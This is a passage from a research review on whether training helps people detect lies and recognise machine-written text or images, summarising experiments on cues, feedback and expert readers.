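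Even worthless lessons seem to reliably change how readily people call a statement a lie. In *Training to detect what?*, Masip, Alonso and colleagues (2008) gave people sham training in detecting either deception or truthfulness, and had them judge statements before and after. People trained to detect deception called more statements lies afterwards, and people trained to detect truthfulness called fewer. An untrained group did not change. Both trained groups also became more confident. Masip and colleagues suggest that people taught signs of lying look for those signs and neglect evidence of honesty.

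Researchers have also used placebos to test training in micro-expressions, flashes of emotion that cross the face in a fraction of a second. People can learn to recognise them, but recognising a flash of fear helps a judge only if liars show it more often than honest people do. In *A test of the micro-expressions training tool*, Jordan, Brimbal and colleagues randomly assigned 90 people to a commercial-style course in micro-expressions, a bogus course or no course. The trained group judged truthfulness no better than the others, but with about 30 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed an effect as small as 0.33. Zloteanu et al. (2020) compared training in recognising emotions with bogus training and no training, and it made no difference to judgments of truthfulness either.

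### What the better lessons taught

The average of 0.33 covers very different kinds of lessons. Hauch and colleagues compared each kind separately with no training, and the table gives the results. The last column is the range of true effects reasonably consistent with the data.

| What people received | Comparisons | Average effect (g) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signs in the content of what people say | 10 | 0.52 | 0.36 to 0.67 |
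| Signs in body language | 7 | 0.28 | 0.12 to 0.45 |
| Signs in body language and voice | 10 | 0.21 | 0.10 to 0.32 |
| Correct feedback only | 4 | 0.19 | 0.02 to 0.36 |
| Placebo lesson or false feedback | 5 | 0.15 | −0.03 to 0.34 |
| Signs in the voice | 4 | 0.03 | −0.25 to 0.31 |

Only the lessons about content are clearly better than the placebos. This fits the research on cues, in which the number of details was among the stronger signs of lying and most gestures were close to useless. Some of the lessons about body language could in principle make trainees worse judges, because they taught them to look for more of a behaviour that later syntheses found liars show less of.

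Feedback did surprisingly little, and without one unusually successful study its effect falls to 0.06. Hauch and colleagues think this is because people learned whether they had been right but not which sign had misled them. Three experiments that combined feedback with instruction in cues had larger effects (0.49, 0.54 and 1.50), but Hauch and colleagues thought these were too few and too inconsistent to average.

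The lessons about content were also unusual in mostly teaching signs of truth. Trainees looked for signs of a real memory, such as plentiful detail, spontaneous corrections, or admitting to having forgotten something. Lessons that taught signs of lying improved accuracy on lies (0.55) but not on truths (−0.05), while lessons that taught signs of truth improved accuracy a great deal on truths (0.78) and only slightly on lies (0.25).

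It is unclear what caused the gain on truths. Every lesson that aimed at truth was also about content, so the data cannot separate the two. Some of the gain may be a shift towards belief, like the one Masip and colleagues produced with a sham lesson. But that would normally make people worse at catching lies, and these trainees got slightly better, so they probably did learn something. The breakdown for truth-aimed lessons rests on only four studies.

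It is also uncertain how far any of this applies to emails. In about four-fifths of the 30 studies, people watched videos with sound. They read transcripts, the closest thing in this literature to judging a written message, in only about one in seven.

### The case for longer training

Supporters of training object that most of these experiments were too weak to test it fairly. Frank and Feeley argued in 2003 that the research might underestimate what training can do, because few studies used high-stakes lies of the kind police officers face. Matsumoto, Hwang and colleagues (2012), in *Positive Effects in Detecting Lies from Training to Recognize Behavioral Anomalies*, add that most of the studies in Frank and Feeley's synthesis either trained people for less than an hour or taught unsubstantiated signs.

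Hauch and colleagues' figures partly support the objection. Among the 14 studies that reported lesson length, the median was 30 minutes. Lessons of 20 minutes or less had no effect (−0.03), those of 21 to 60 minutes had an effect of 0.39, and longer ones had an effect of 0.49, although only three studies were in the last group. Lessons that people only heard or watched also had no effect, while those that included written instructions had an effect of about 0.45. These results give little reason to expect that a short awareness video will teach the public to spot lies.

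Matsumoto and colleagues, including Frank, tested a much longer programme. They followed 56 senior law-enforcement officers, averaging nearly 18 years of experience, through two concurrent courses at the FBI National Academy. One course dealt with the wording of statements and the other with facial expressions, gestures and voice. Each had 22 two-hour classes over ten weeks, so the two together came to about 88 hours. Before and after the courses, the officers judged ten short clips of people who were either telling the truth or lying about a theft or an opinion. The people in the clips stood to lose money if the interrogator disbelieved them, and some had been told they would also have to sit through blasts of loud noise.

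Accuracy rose from 51% to 62%, and this time the officers improved on both kinds of statement, from 48% to 63% on lies and from 55% to 61% on truths. By the usual formulas, d′ rose from about 0.07 to about 0.60 while c moved only from 0.09 to −0.02, so nearly all of the gain was in skill. This is the best training result in this literature that does not look like increased suspicion.

There was no control group, however, and the improvement was uneven. On the clips about theft, accuracy rose from 43% to 68%. On the clips about opinions it fell from 60% to 54%, a change small enough to be chance. A group that scores 43% on a handful of clips has done worse than guessing, and is likely to do better next time whatever happens in between. Studies without a control group may overstate training for this sort of reason. In Hauch and colleagues' review, two before-and-after studies of a computer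 course, neither with a control group, had an average effect of 0.69. Six before-and-after studies that did have control groups averaged 0.18. (The two figures come from different calculations, so the comparison is only rough.)

Matsumoto and colleagues argue that a placebo would not have helped such experienced officers. They add that officers who were only trying harder might have spent longer on the second test, and these officers did not. Both points are reasonable, but they do not replace a control group. Matsumoto and Hwang also belong to Humintell, a company that sells training in reading expressions, and the course used such exercises. Even if the result is taken at face value, 88 hours of teaching produced only about one more correct answer in ten. Long training does not guarantee success either. Levine cites an experiment in which airport security agents had two weeks of training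 in suspicious signs and still missed 97% of the mock passengers.

### Teaching one good sign

More recent research has tried teaching people fewer signs. Verschuere, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *The use-the-best heuristic facilitates deception detection*, suspected that people do badly partly because they try to combine too many weak and conflicting signs. They told participants to use only the best available sign, which they took to be how detailed a statement is.

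In two of their nine studies, 338 people read handwritten alibis by students. The honest students had been going about their business on campus, and the liars had just staged the theft of an exam. Some readers rated how truthful each alibi was, using any signs they liked. Others rated only its level of detail or only how easily someone could verify it. The researchers then used each alibi's average rating to sort lies from truths. They sorted 50% to 52% of the alibis correctly using ratings of truthfulness, 65% to 67% using ratings of detail, and 69% to 70% using ratings of verifiability.

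A single reader would probably do worse than these averages. To guard against overfitting, the researchers took the cut-off from one study and applied it to the other, but both studies used the same 64 alibis, so this tested the rule on new readers but not on new alibis.

In a later study, closer to real use, four interviewers questioned 44 people face to face and scored each account for detail from 0 to 10. Their rule was to believe any account that scored six or more. They accepted 91% of the honest accounts and caught 67% of the lies, which gives a d′ of about 1.8, far above anything in the training literature. With only 44 accounts, the true figure could be much lower.

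Which sign people used mattered as much as simplicity. When Verschuere and colleagues had people rate how much speakers in videos looked away, liars and truth-tellers got nearly the same ratings. When people rated the same videos on detail, the ratings of the two groups differed a great deal.

It is less clear whether one sign is better than several. In two studies from the original research, people who considered only detail were right 59% and 66% of the time, compared with 54% and 59% for people who considered detail and three other verbal signs. Zickfeld and Elbæk (2025), in *A comment on "The use-the-best heuristic facilitates deception detection"*, repeated the comparison with 549 people. Those who used detail with a fixed rule for turning the score into a verdict were right 67% of the time, those who used four signs 64%, and those who used detail without a fixed rule 62%. The advantage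 of a single sign mostly disappeared. But all three groups had been told to look for detail, and all three did considerably better than the 54% typical of untrained judges. This is some of the best evidence that a short instruction can help people judge accounts of what someone did.

Knowing a valid sign of lying may not make people better judges unless they are also told to use it. In *I Told You So!*, a study of what people believe about verbal cues, participants with more accurate beliefs were slightly better at recognising truths but no better at recognising lies. Few participants held many accurate beliefs, so the study could have missed a modest effect.

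The instruction to look for detail worked well partly because detail was an unusually good sign of honesty in these statements. In one set of interview transcripts that Verschuere and colleagues used, the honest accounts contained more details than the lies (d = 0.96), a difference about three times the average in the wider research (d = 0.30). Someone who counted details perfectly would be right about 68% of the time with a difference of 0.96 and 56% with a difference of 0.30. All the speakers were describing recent events, the honest ones were able and willing to be specific, and the liars lied because a researcher had asked them to. Verschuere and colleagues expect that liars with more at stake would be more likely to add detail to their stories.

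## Which signs do people take for machine writing, and are they right?

Newer advice about scams often replaces signs of lying with signs of machine writing, such as polish, stock words and em dashes. These could be much better cues to authorship than averted eyes are to lying, because a language model learns to write in a very different way from a person. Whether they help depends on how often each sign occurs in machine text and whether readers look for the common ones.

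Jakesch, Hancock and Naaman (2023), in *Human heuristics for AI-generated language are flawed*, measured which signs people take for machine writing and whether they are right. In six experiments, 4,600 participants read short self-descriptions of the kind people post online. In each of the three main experiments, half of the texts came from real Airbnb hosts, users of the dating site OkCupid, or freelancers looking for work on Guru.com. OpenAI models from before ChatGPT wrote the other half, GPT-2 for the hosts and its larger successor, GPT-3, for the other two groups. The researchers first trained each model further on tens of thousands of real profiles so that it would imitate their style.

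Each participant judged 12 or 16 profiles. Accuracy was 50% to 52%, and 51.7% overall, when guessing would give 50%. A $3 bonus for getting at least nine out of twelve right did not help, and no demographic group did better than the others. Participants rated 53.8% of the profiles as human. Together with the overall accuracy, this implies a d′ of about 0.09, lower than the 0.24 Bond and DePaulo found for lies.

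Still, different readers agreed about the same profile slightly more often than chance would produce (Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for complete agreement, was 0.07). If people agree with one another but not with the truth, they probably share some mistaken ideas about machine writing. When the researchers asked participants to explain a verdict, 40% of the answers mentioned content, such as family or life experiences, which readers took as signs of a person. Another 28% mentioned grammar, and 24% tone. Some readers thought grammatical errors were a sign of a poor machine, and others thought they were a sign of a fallible human.

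### Right, backwards and irrelevant

People often misreport their own reasons, so Jakesch and colleagues also used readers' verdicts to work out which features they had responded to. They measured about 180 features of each profile, most of them by computer, and paid 1,300 other people to mark profiles that seemed nonsensical, repetitive or ungrammatical. They then narrowed the list to 15 features and used the same 15 in two regressions. One predicted whether a reader would suspect a profile, based on 38,866 judgments. The other predicted whether a machine had written it, based on 4,690 profiles. Readers are right to distrust a feature if it raises both their suspicion and the real odds of machine authorship.

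The table gives odds ratios for nine of the features. A ratio above 1 means the odds rise as the feature becomes more prominent, a ratio below 1 means they fall, and a ratio of 1 means there is no link.

| Feature of the profile | Odds that a reader suspected a machine | Odds that a machine wrote it | Readers' belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonsensical content | 1.11 | 1.23 | Right |
| Repetition | 1.08 | 1.47 | Right |
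| Conversational words | 0.95 | 0.90 | Right |
| Grammatical errors | 1.05 | 0.85 | Backwards |
| Rare word pairs | 1.04 | 0.67 | Backwards |
| Long words | 1.03 | 0.78 | Backwards |
| Contractions | 0.95 | 1.13 | Backwards |
| First-person pronouns | 0.93 | 0.99 | Irrelevant |
| Family words | 0.91 | 1.01 | Irrelevant |

Rare word pairs were the best sign of a human author in the table, but readers took them as a slight sign of a machine. Models tend to produce likely word combinations, which may be why the unusual ones came mostly from people. Profiles that mentioned family were among those readers trusted most, though the models wrote about family just as often as people did.

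Readers could have done better by relying only on nonsense and repetition. Jakesch and colleagues tested a simple rule that classified a profile as machine-written if at least a third of the people marking it found it nonsensical or repetitive. The rule was right 58.8% of the time. Its accuracy was limited because the valid signs were rare. The markers found repetition in only 12.7% of the machine profiles and 7.1% of the human ones.

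False beliefs explain only part of the failure. All of the readers' ratios are close to 1, so no single feature influenced them much, and a program given all 15 features could predict a reader's verdict only 57.6% of the time. Verdicts probably depended a good deal on guesswork or on factors particular to each reader.

Even so, the shared beliefs were strong enough to exploit. For three more experiments, the researchers generated a large number of profiles and used programs trained on the earlier judgments to select the fifth that readers were most likely to think human. New participants rated these profiles as human 65.7% of the time, compared with 51.7% for human-written profiles and 51.6% for ordinary machine-written ones. With the selected profiles as the targets and the human-written ones as the comparison, d′ is about −0.36, so these readers would have done better by reversing every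 judgment. The researchers achieved this by selecting from the model's output, without improving the model. A scammer without this data could try something similar by asking a chatbot to mention children in a profile.

### The reasons people give now

Readers today have seen far more machine writing, and they do somewhat better. Kalashnikova, De Bufala and colleagues (2026), in *TURING*, had 214 people judge 500 texts, half of them machine-written, across ten genres. They were correct about 59% of the time, with a slight tendency to answer "human", and did better on factual and highly structured texts than on complex genres. Two automated detection tools reached 88% on the same material.

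Participants could also justify each verdict by choosing from a list of descriptions. Those who suspected a machine tended to choose monotony or a lack of cohesion or coherence. But accuracy varied very little with the reasons they chose. The measurable features of the texts also did not reliably predict the verdicts after the researchers corrected for testing many of them. People may have judged by general impression and then picked a reason that fitted their verdict.

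*Contextuality and Contradictions* (Morgenstern, Zimmerman and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 74 high-school and university students in Vermont about how they recognize AI writing, but did not test whether their reasons were correct. More than 90% thought they could at least sometimes tell when AI had written something, but the students contradicted one another about how. Some named flowery language and long sentences, while others named plain vocabulary and short ones. They also disagreed about whether grammatical mistakes or the absence of them was a sign of AI. One student described AI writing as having both extremely formal grammar and many grammatical errors.

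The same researchers analysed 11,882 tags that editors of the English Wikipedia had placed on pages they suspected of containing AI-generated text, about half of them with a stated reason. The students thought AI writing was neutral, unemotional and unwilling to take a side, while the editors complained that it was promotional and over-enthusiastic. Morgenstern and colleagues attribute this difference to context. A student expects a friend to have opinions and an editor expects an encyclopedia to have none, so each notices writing that does not fit. If they are right, people often call a text machine-written because it seems inappropriate for its context.

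Both groups may also have been partly right about the texts they meet. In *Frontier models need only one text* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026), leading language models explained how they recognised one another's writing. They described OpenAI's GPT as hedging its claims and Google's Gemini as piling up adjectives, intensifiers and clichés. If these descriptions are accurate, machine writing has no single tone that people could learn to recognise.

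### The Wikipedia editors' list

The most detailed public catalogue of signs is Wikipedia's guide to signs of AI writing, which volunteers who clean up machine-written articles compiled from thousands of examples. They argue that a model drifts towards whatever is statistically likely, so it replaces odd, specific facts with generic praise. In their example, "inventor of the first train-coupling device" becomes "a revolutionary titan of industry". The signs they list include:

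- claims that a minor subject "stands as a testament" to something or marks a turning point
- comments tacked onto the end of a sentence with an "-ing" verb, such as "highlighting its importance"
- clusters of favourite words, such as "pivotal", "showcase" and "vibrant"
- "serves as" or "boasts" where most people would write "is" or "has"
- constructions such as "not just X, but Y", and things grouped in threes
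- too many em dashes or too much bold type
- leftovers from the chatbot itself, such as "I hope this helps" or a blank for the sender's name

The leftovers are close to proof that someone pasted in a chatbot's answer. The other signs are a matter of degree. The editors caution that people use all of these phrases too, because models learned from human writing. One or two favourite words may be coincidence, and em dashes mean little without other signs. The list is for encyclopedia articles, and some of it may not apply elsewhere. The editors also advise readers not to rely too much on their own judgment.

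The guide separately lists indicators that do not work, including perfect grammar, "bland" or "robotic" prose, and "fancy" or formal prose. The students in Vermont named all of these. Jakesch and colleagues' figures help explain why perfect grammar is a poor sign. Their annotators found grammatical problems in 14.8% of the machine profiles and 19.6% of the human ones. A profile without problems was therefore only 1.06 times (85.2 / 80.4) as likely to come from a machine as from a person. Even if the machine had never made a mistake, the ratio would have been only 1.24 (100 / 80.4), because most people also write a short profile without noticeable errors.

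The guide is based on experience, and nobody seems to have tested it sign by sign. Its use on Wikipedia also makes it hard to correct, because editors would tag articles that had a false sign from the guide, and those articles would then look like evidence for the sign. Morgenstern and colleagues found that 66 of the 797 editors who placed tags had also edited the guide, and that editors who cited it used a narrower range of reasons than those who did not. Between December 2025 and September 2026, the share of reasons that named a feature of the text fell from about 80% to under 20%, as editors increasingly linked only to the guide or to a noticeboard for suspected AI text.

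### What counting shows

Researchers can check such signs by counting features in large collections of human and machine text. *Attribution Quality in AI-Generated Content* (2025) summarises a study by Reinhart and colleagues, who gave models 500 words of a human text and asked them to write the next 500. Models trained to follow instructions, as chatbots are, used present-participle clauses (the "-ing" phrases in the Wikipedia guide) two to five times as often as people did. They used nominalisations (nouns made from verbs or adjectives, such as "commitment") 1.5 to 2 times as often. GPT-4o used "camaraderie" and "palpable" at more than 100 times the human rate.

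The "base" versions of one model, which had not had this extra training, imitated human text better. This may partly explain why participants in Jakesch and colleagues' study had so few signs to find, since GPT-2 and GPT-3 were also base models, further trained on real profiles.

Some of the beliefs that Jakesch and colleagues found to be backwards or irrelevant are now correct. In *How Human-Like Are Large Language Models?* (2026), every model used longer words than people did in every collection, from spoken conversation to academic writing. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) reports that when three models revised people's essays, pronouns fell by 40% to 60% and adjectives rose by 57% to 90%. Readers therefore now have some evidence for taking "I" as a sign of a human writer. But pronouns also fell by 31% to 56% when the models made only minimal edits, so an essay that a person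 wrote and a chatbot tidied up could show the same signs as one written entirely by the chatbot.

Readers correctly treated repetition as a sign of machine writing in 2023, and it still seems to be one. *Literary Non-Style in LLM-Generated Text* (2026) compared human and machine samples of about eight million words each. The human sample contained 122,758 different words and the machine sample 46,260. One machine-written book contained 16 uses of "despite these challenges", a phrase the Wikipedia guide also lists. These findings fit awkwardly with another entry in the guide, that models use synonyms to avoid repeating a word. A model may do both, varying the name of its subject within a paragraph while repeating stock phrases throughout a book.

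Many other signs depend on the kind of text. In *Comparing LLM-generated and human-authored news text using formal syntactic theory* (2025), the human journalists used more participial clauses than the models (1,736 against an average of 1,116), the reverse of what Reinhart and colleagues found. In scientific writing, *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026) associates conjunctions with human authors, but the models that revised essays added them. Someone who learned either sign from one kind of text and applied it to another would do worse than someone untrained.

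Em dashes have become more common in medical research as well as on the web. *Em-ergence of the em-dash* (2026) found that the share of medical preprints with an em dash in the discussion section roughly tripled after chatbots arrived, to almost one in five in 2025. If writers' earlier habits have continued, about a third of the papers with an em dash would have had one anyway. The rest may reflect anything from a chatbot writing the whole section to a chatbot translating it or correcting the English.

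Signs of a person may be more reliable than signs of a machine. *IdeaLens* (2026) tested 79 proposed signs of whether a person or a model had come up with the ideas in a text. Of the 37 proposed signs of a person, 36 were correct, compared with 28 of the 42 proposed signs of a model. The better signs of a person included sources that readers could find and claims they could check, although each was only moderately associated with human ideas (0.67 and 0.66, where 0.5 means no association). Similarly, people in lie-detection training learn more from signs of truth than from signs of lying.

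### Why short messages are harder

A difference in frequency helps a reader only if the text is long enough to show it. Suppose people write one participial clause per 100 words and a model writes three, which is within the range Reinhart and colleagues measured. If the clauses fall at random, a 50-word message contains 0.5 of them on average when a person writes it and 1.5 when the model does. The best rule is to suspect any message with at least one. It catches 78% of the model's messages and wrongly flags 39% of the human ones, so it is right about 69% of the time. In a 500-word text the averages are 5 and 15, and suspecting any text with ten or more is right about 95% of the time.

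Real people differ a lot, so the true figures would be lower. The base rates are also invented. But the effect of length is general, and it makes the method less useful against scams, many of which arrive as short emails or texts. The method also requires counting participial clauses, which few people do while reading their messages.

Software's accuracy shows how large the differences between human and machine writing are. Desai and colleagues gave leading language models one document at a time, without tools or examples to compare it with, and asked who had written it. Across 36,427 documents, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon caught 97% of the texts that a model had written entirely and wrongly flagged one of 9,687 texts that people had written in English, a d′ of about 5.6. The documents averaged 751 words. The models did less well on human drafts that a machine had rewritten or polished, where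 the best of them were right about 80% of the time in a smaller sample. The cues they cited included hedged claims, explicitly stated morals and, as a sign of human ideas, precise factual detail.

### Two different failures

The main limit on detecting lies was that the signs are weak. Machine writing has much stronger signs, which software can find almost every time in a long text, but readers often look at the wrong things.

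Hartwig and Bond found that the cues people use to judge lies match the valid cues very closely. Jakesch and colleagues' regressions allow a rough estimate of the same match for machine writing. Across all 15 features of the profiles, the log odds ratios for validity and for use have a correlation of only about 0.07. The exact number means little, because this calculation treats the features as unrelated to one another, which they are not. Still, it is so far below the figure for lies that better signs would probably help much more here than with lies.

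At least some people can see the differences that software finds between human and machine writing. The Wikipedia guide cites a preprint in which people who used language models heavily recognised machine-written articles about 90% of the time, while people who rarely used them did only slightly better than chance.

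## Can people learn to recognise machine-written text?

If readers mostly look for the wrong signs, teaching them the right ones ought to help. In *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold*, Clark, August and colleagues (2021) tested three short lessons using GPT-2 and GPT-3, before ChatGPT existed. They hired judges on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Each judge read five passages of one type (stories, local news or recipes), each a little over 100 words long, and rated them from "definitely human-written" to "definitely machine-generated". Without a lesson, judges were right 57.9% of the time when the machine was GPT-2 and 49.9% of the time, no better than guessing, when it was GPT-3.

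Another 1,170 judges took a lesson before they judged the GPT-3 passages. Some read instructions that told them to look for repetition and factual mistakes and warned that grammar, spelling and style could mislead them. Others practised on three passages, and after each one they saw the right answer and a short explanation of the clues to its author. The rest saw each of those three passages beside one from the other source, human or machine, and picked the machine-written one before getting the answer and explanation.

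The last three columns of the results table are calculated from the accuracy and the share of "human" answers that Clark and colleagues report, assuming that half the passages were machine-written.

| Lesson | Accuracy | Machine passages flagged | Human passages flagged | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 35% | 35% | 0.0 |
| Instructions | 52% | 39% | 35% | 0.1 |
| Explained examples | 55% | 50% | 39% | 0.3 |
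| Explained pairs | 53% | 51% | 45% | 0.2 |

The instructions come closest to a published list of signs, and their advice was sound. Jakesch and colleagues later found that repetition was a valid cue and that readers drew the wrong conclusion from grammatical errors. But the instructions raised accuracy by only two points, and Clark and colleagues note that they were also the easiest type of training to ignore.

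The explained examples helped most. Judges who practised on them flagged many more machine passages and only a few more human ones, so they had mostly become better at telling the two apart. In a sample of comments, theirs were twice as likely as those of untrained judges to be about content, and less likely to be about form, such as spelling and style. The explained pairs mostly made people more suspicious, since judges flagged 16 percentage points more of the machine passages but also 10 points more of the human ones.

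Later authors summarise these results differently. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026), a study of Amazon reviews that accuse books of being machine-written, summarises them as "Training does not close the gap". Milička, Marklová and colleagues (2025), in *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts*, write that all three methods helped but only the examples had a significant effect. Both summaries are defensible. Across all the passages, only the gain from examples was statistically significant, and no lesson produced a significant gain within stories, news or recipes alone. The examples helped most with stories (8.6 points) and hardly at all with news (1.9 points).

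### Learning from the answers

Clark and colleagues showed judges the right answers for at most three practice rounds. Jakesch and colleagues gave feedback for longer in their experiment with freelancers' profiles, where half of the 1,000 participants learned after each of 12 profiles whether they had been right. They scored 51.2%, against 50.3% for those who got no feedback. Each figure is based on about 6,000 judgments, so the true gain in average accuracy was probably below three percentage points.

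Milička and colleagues found much more learning. They gave GPT-4o the first 500 words of passages from a varied collection of Czech writing and asked it to continue each one in the same style. They cut matching pieces of about 100 words from the model's continuation and the real one. Their 254 participants, nearly all graduates and with an average age of 24, saw 17 of these pairs and chose the text that a person had written. After each choice, half of them saw both texts again, labelled as human or machine. The other half saw only their overall result at the end.

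The feedback group was right 65.1% of the time and the other group 55.4%. Only the feedback group improved during the session. If the fitted slope held throughout, a typical participant with feedback went from about 55% correct at the start to about 74% at the end. The results for individual pairs were noisy, though, and the feedback group was consistently ahead only in the second half.

People learned, in part, to drop bad rules. A few participants without feedback were wrong most of the time, which suggests that they consistently followed a backwards rule, but no one in the feedback group was wrong most of the time. Participants also said which text in each pair was easier to read, and they tended to assume that a human had written it. Without feedback, the odds of a right answer were about 7.9 times as high when the human text was the more readable one. With feedback, they were only 3.4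 times as high, so people relied on readability less once they saw that it could mislead them.

Teachers also seem to get better at spotting machine-written essays after being shown the correct answers. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *ArguGPT*, gave 43 English instructors in China ten essays, half by learners of English and half by models ranging from GPT-2 to the one behind the first ChatGPT. The instructors then learned which essays were machine-written, wrote down what they had noticed, and judged ten more. Their accuracy rose from 61.6% to 67.7%. They caught more of the machine essays (48% before, 56% after) and correctly identified more of the human ones (75% before, 80% after), so they did not simply become more suspicious. But the study had no control group, and with 430 judgments in each round, a gain of six points is near the limit of what chance could produce.

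One experiment suggests that showing people the right answers does not teach them to spot machine-written text unless they also make an effort. In *Real or Fake Text?*, Dugan, Ippolito and colleagues (2022) had students on an artificial intelligence course play a game in which a passage starts as human writing and may switch to a model's. The player reads one sentence at a time and tries to stop at the first machine-written one. Players saw the right answer after every round. One section of the course earned the same extra credit whatever their scores, and they did not improve with practice (the correlation between rounds played and score was −0.06). The other section earned credit in proportion to their scores and also got a detailed guide to the errors models make, and they improved (the correlation was 0.42).

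Dugan and colleagues changed the reward and the guide together, so their design cannot show which mattered. Of the answers in an exit survey, whether a player had read the guide best predicted their score. This is mild evidence for teaching the signs, though conscientious students are more likely both to read a guide and to play carefully. The models were also of the GPT-2 generation, whose errors were much easier to describe than those of newer models, such as a recipe that adds cream that is not in its ingredient list.

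### Experience without lessons

The best results come from people with no training. In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) paid freelancers to judge English non-fiction articles of up to 1,000 words. Half came from American newspapers and magazines, and language models wrote the other half from the same titles and subtitles. The readers never found out which answers were right. Five of them judged all 300 articles, and their majority vote was wrong about only one.

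Russell and colleagues first tested five readers of varied backgrounds on 60 articles. Four of them did not use language models, or did not use them for writing, and they were right about 52% of the time. The fifth edited machine-written text every day and was nearly perfect. Russell and colleagues kept the fifth reader and recruited four more people with similar backgrounds, who all did about as well on the same articles. The fifth reader's score proves little, because that reader was kept for scoring well. The four recruits' scores do test whether other people with that background can recognise machine-written text, but four is a small sample.

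The test also does not show that using chatbots caused the skill, because no one assigned the five to use them. They were freelancers with experience of work such as editing and copywriting, and people who do that for a living may notice style more than others. Still, their daily work resembles feedback training. Someone who spends years prompting a chatbot and correcting its drafts reads thousands of passages knowing who wrote them, far more than the 17 labelled pairs in the Czech experiment.

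The majority vote also overstates how well each reader did. Individually, the five were right about 79% to 96% of the 300 articles, averaging about 91%. If five people are each right 90% of the time and make their mistakes independently, a majority of them will be right 99% of the time. Someone reading an email alone doesn't get that benefit. One of the five, who had caught 93% of the GPT-4o articles even after paraphrasing, caught only 17% of those by OpenAI's o1-pro, and none after Russell and colleagues told o1-pro which signs to avoid. That reader had taken contractions and slang as signs of a human writer.

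Other 2026 work partly repeats the result with newer models. In *Does AI-Generated Scientific Text Follow Human Argumentation Patterns?* (2026), one reader judged 120 introductions to scientific papers, half of them by Anthropic's Claude, without knowing the proportion. The reader was right about 108, mistaking six human introductions for Claude's and six of Claude's for human, which gives a d′ of about 2.6. This shows that a prepared reader can still recognise machine-written text, but a test of one person, whom the study describes as informed, can't show how common the skill is.

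Ramos (2026), in *Is it Cake or is it AI?*, reviewed 30 studies from 2025 and 2026 and found that most accuracy rates for text clustered around chance. Two people who assess applicants to a physical therapy programme did far better, correctly judging 97% and 99% of personal statements. Knowing the subject did little to help most other professionals. Experienced oral surgeons correctly judged 54% of manuscripts in their field, and members of a medical school's admissions committee correctly judged 56% of personal statements. Ramos treats the number of judges as the sample size, even when each judged many texts, so the review probably understates how many of these results are better than chance. Familiarity with machine writing seems to separate good judges from bad ones more than familiarity with the topic does.

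It is not settled whether using AI often helps people recognise machine-written text. In Milička and colleagues' experiment, how often participants used AI had no detectable link with accuracy, with or without feedback. This may be because Milička and colleagues asked about any use of AI, while Russell and colleagues' experts used it for writing. Russell and colleagues' four weak readers included people who used chatbots for other things, which fits this explanation, but four people are too few to establish it.

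Russell and colleagues asked their experts to write down the clues they used and compiled these into a guidebook covering vocabulary, sentence structure and quotations, among other things. They expect explicit training to make readers better, because each expert noticed different things. Only one, for example, had spotted that most of the GPT-4o articles contained someone called Emily or Sarah. They did not test the guidebook on novices, but they did give it to language models acting as judges. GPT-4o, answering directly, caught 71.3% of the machine articles and wrongly flagged 6.7% of the human ones. With the guidebook it caught 76.0% and wrongly flagged 8.7%. Its d′ was about 2.1 both times, so the guidebook led it to flag more articles without making it better at telling the two kinds apart. When GPT-4o reasoned step by step first, the guidebook raised d′ slightly, from about 1.9 to 2.0,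 but its larger effect was to increase the number of articles flagged, both machine and human.

### Practice on its own

People might also improve simply by judging many texts. Participants in the TURING experiment made about 37 judgments each on average. Kalashnikova and colleagues found a learning effect of 0.1% to 0.2%, which they called practically negligible.

In *Can Humans Tell?* (Loth, Kappes and Pahl, 2026), participants read short news items on a website and used separate sliders to judge whether a machine wrote each item and whether it was fake. Their accuracy rose over the first 15 to 20 items. After about 30 it declined, and they increasingly answered "fake", which Loth and colleagues attribute to fatigue.

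There are good reasons to doubt that the early gain in accuracy reflects learning. About 98% of the items were machine-written, so anyone who grew readier to answer "machine" would have become more accurate without learning to tell the two apart. *Eroding the Truth-Default* (2026), an earlier analysis from the same team, found that people's scores moved towards "machine" early in a session and then levelled off. The researchers interpret this as learning too, but people could just as well have been growing more suspicious. The late decline is based on a minority of participants, since half judged 12 items or fewer and three-quarters stopped by about 22. The published totals also conflict. If 1,054 people had judged at least five items each, there would be at least 5,270 judgments, but Loth and colleagues report 2,318.

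The drift towards "fake" is still worth taking seriously because it concerns the deception judgment. In the earlier analysis too, people got worse at spotting fake news over a long session, while their judgments of who wrote it stayed fairly stable. If that is right, a tired reader with a full inbox will make more false accusations of lying, even if they remain as good at recognising machine-written text.

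### A course on images

Researchers have tested training more thoroughly on pictures than on text. In *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination*, Kamali, Gerstner and colleagues (2026) had 32 US government intelligence analysts judge 40 images as real or AI-generated, take a 30-minute course from an expert, and judge another 40. The course used 50 AI-generated examples to show several kinds of flaws, such as impossible hands, waxy textures and inconsistent shadows. It also included seven real photographs with ordinary flaws, such as compression marks, so that analysts would not take every oddity as proof of AI. The expert warned them not to rely on any single sign.

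Kamali and colleagues report that the course raised accuracy by 9 points from 72%, mainly through a 14-point gain on real photographs. That would be unusual, since training in earlier experiments with portraits mostly improved people's judgments of fake faces and made them more suspicious of real ones.

However, their published estimates imply a smaller gain. Half the analysts saw one set of images before the course and a second set after it, and the other half saw the sets in the opposite order. On the first set, analysts who had not yet taken the course were right 72% of the time, and those who had taken it were right 78% of the time. On the second set, the figures were 68% and 73%. The course therefore added five or six points. The 9-point figure is a statistical interaction between the order of the sets and the stage of the experiment. The effect of the course cancels out of that interaction,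 which leaves twice the difference in difficulty between the two sets.

The same calculation, done separately for each kind of image, gives a gain of about 3 points on real photographs and 8 on AI-generated ones. This agrees with Kamali and colleagues' own signal detection analysis, in which d′ rose by 0.36 and c fell by 0.12. The fall in c is a slight shift towards answering "AI-generated" and could be chance. If the analysts had improved mainly on real photographs, c would have risen.

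The rise in d′ is good evidence that the analysts got better at telling the images apart. Some of the improvement may have come from practice rather than the course, and there was no untrained group to test this. Kamali and colleagues also cite an experiment by Bray, Johnson and Kleinberg (2023) that is closer to the popular advice. Participants received written checklists of visual signs, without example pictures or feedback, and did not improve significantly.

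### Why the results differ

The table compares the main results. For Clark and colleagues, it shows only the most successful lesson. The last column is the gain in d′, calculated from the published figures except for the images, where Kamali and colleagues report it.

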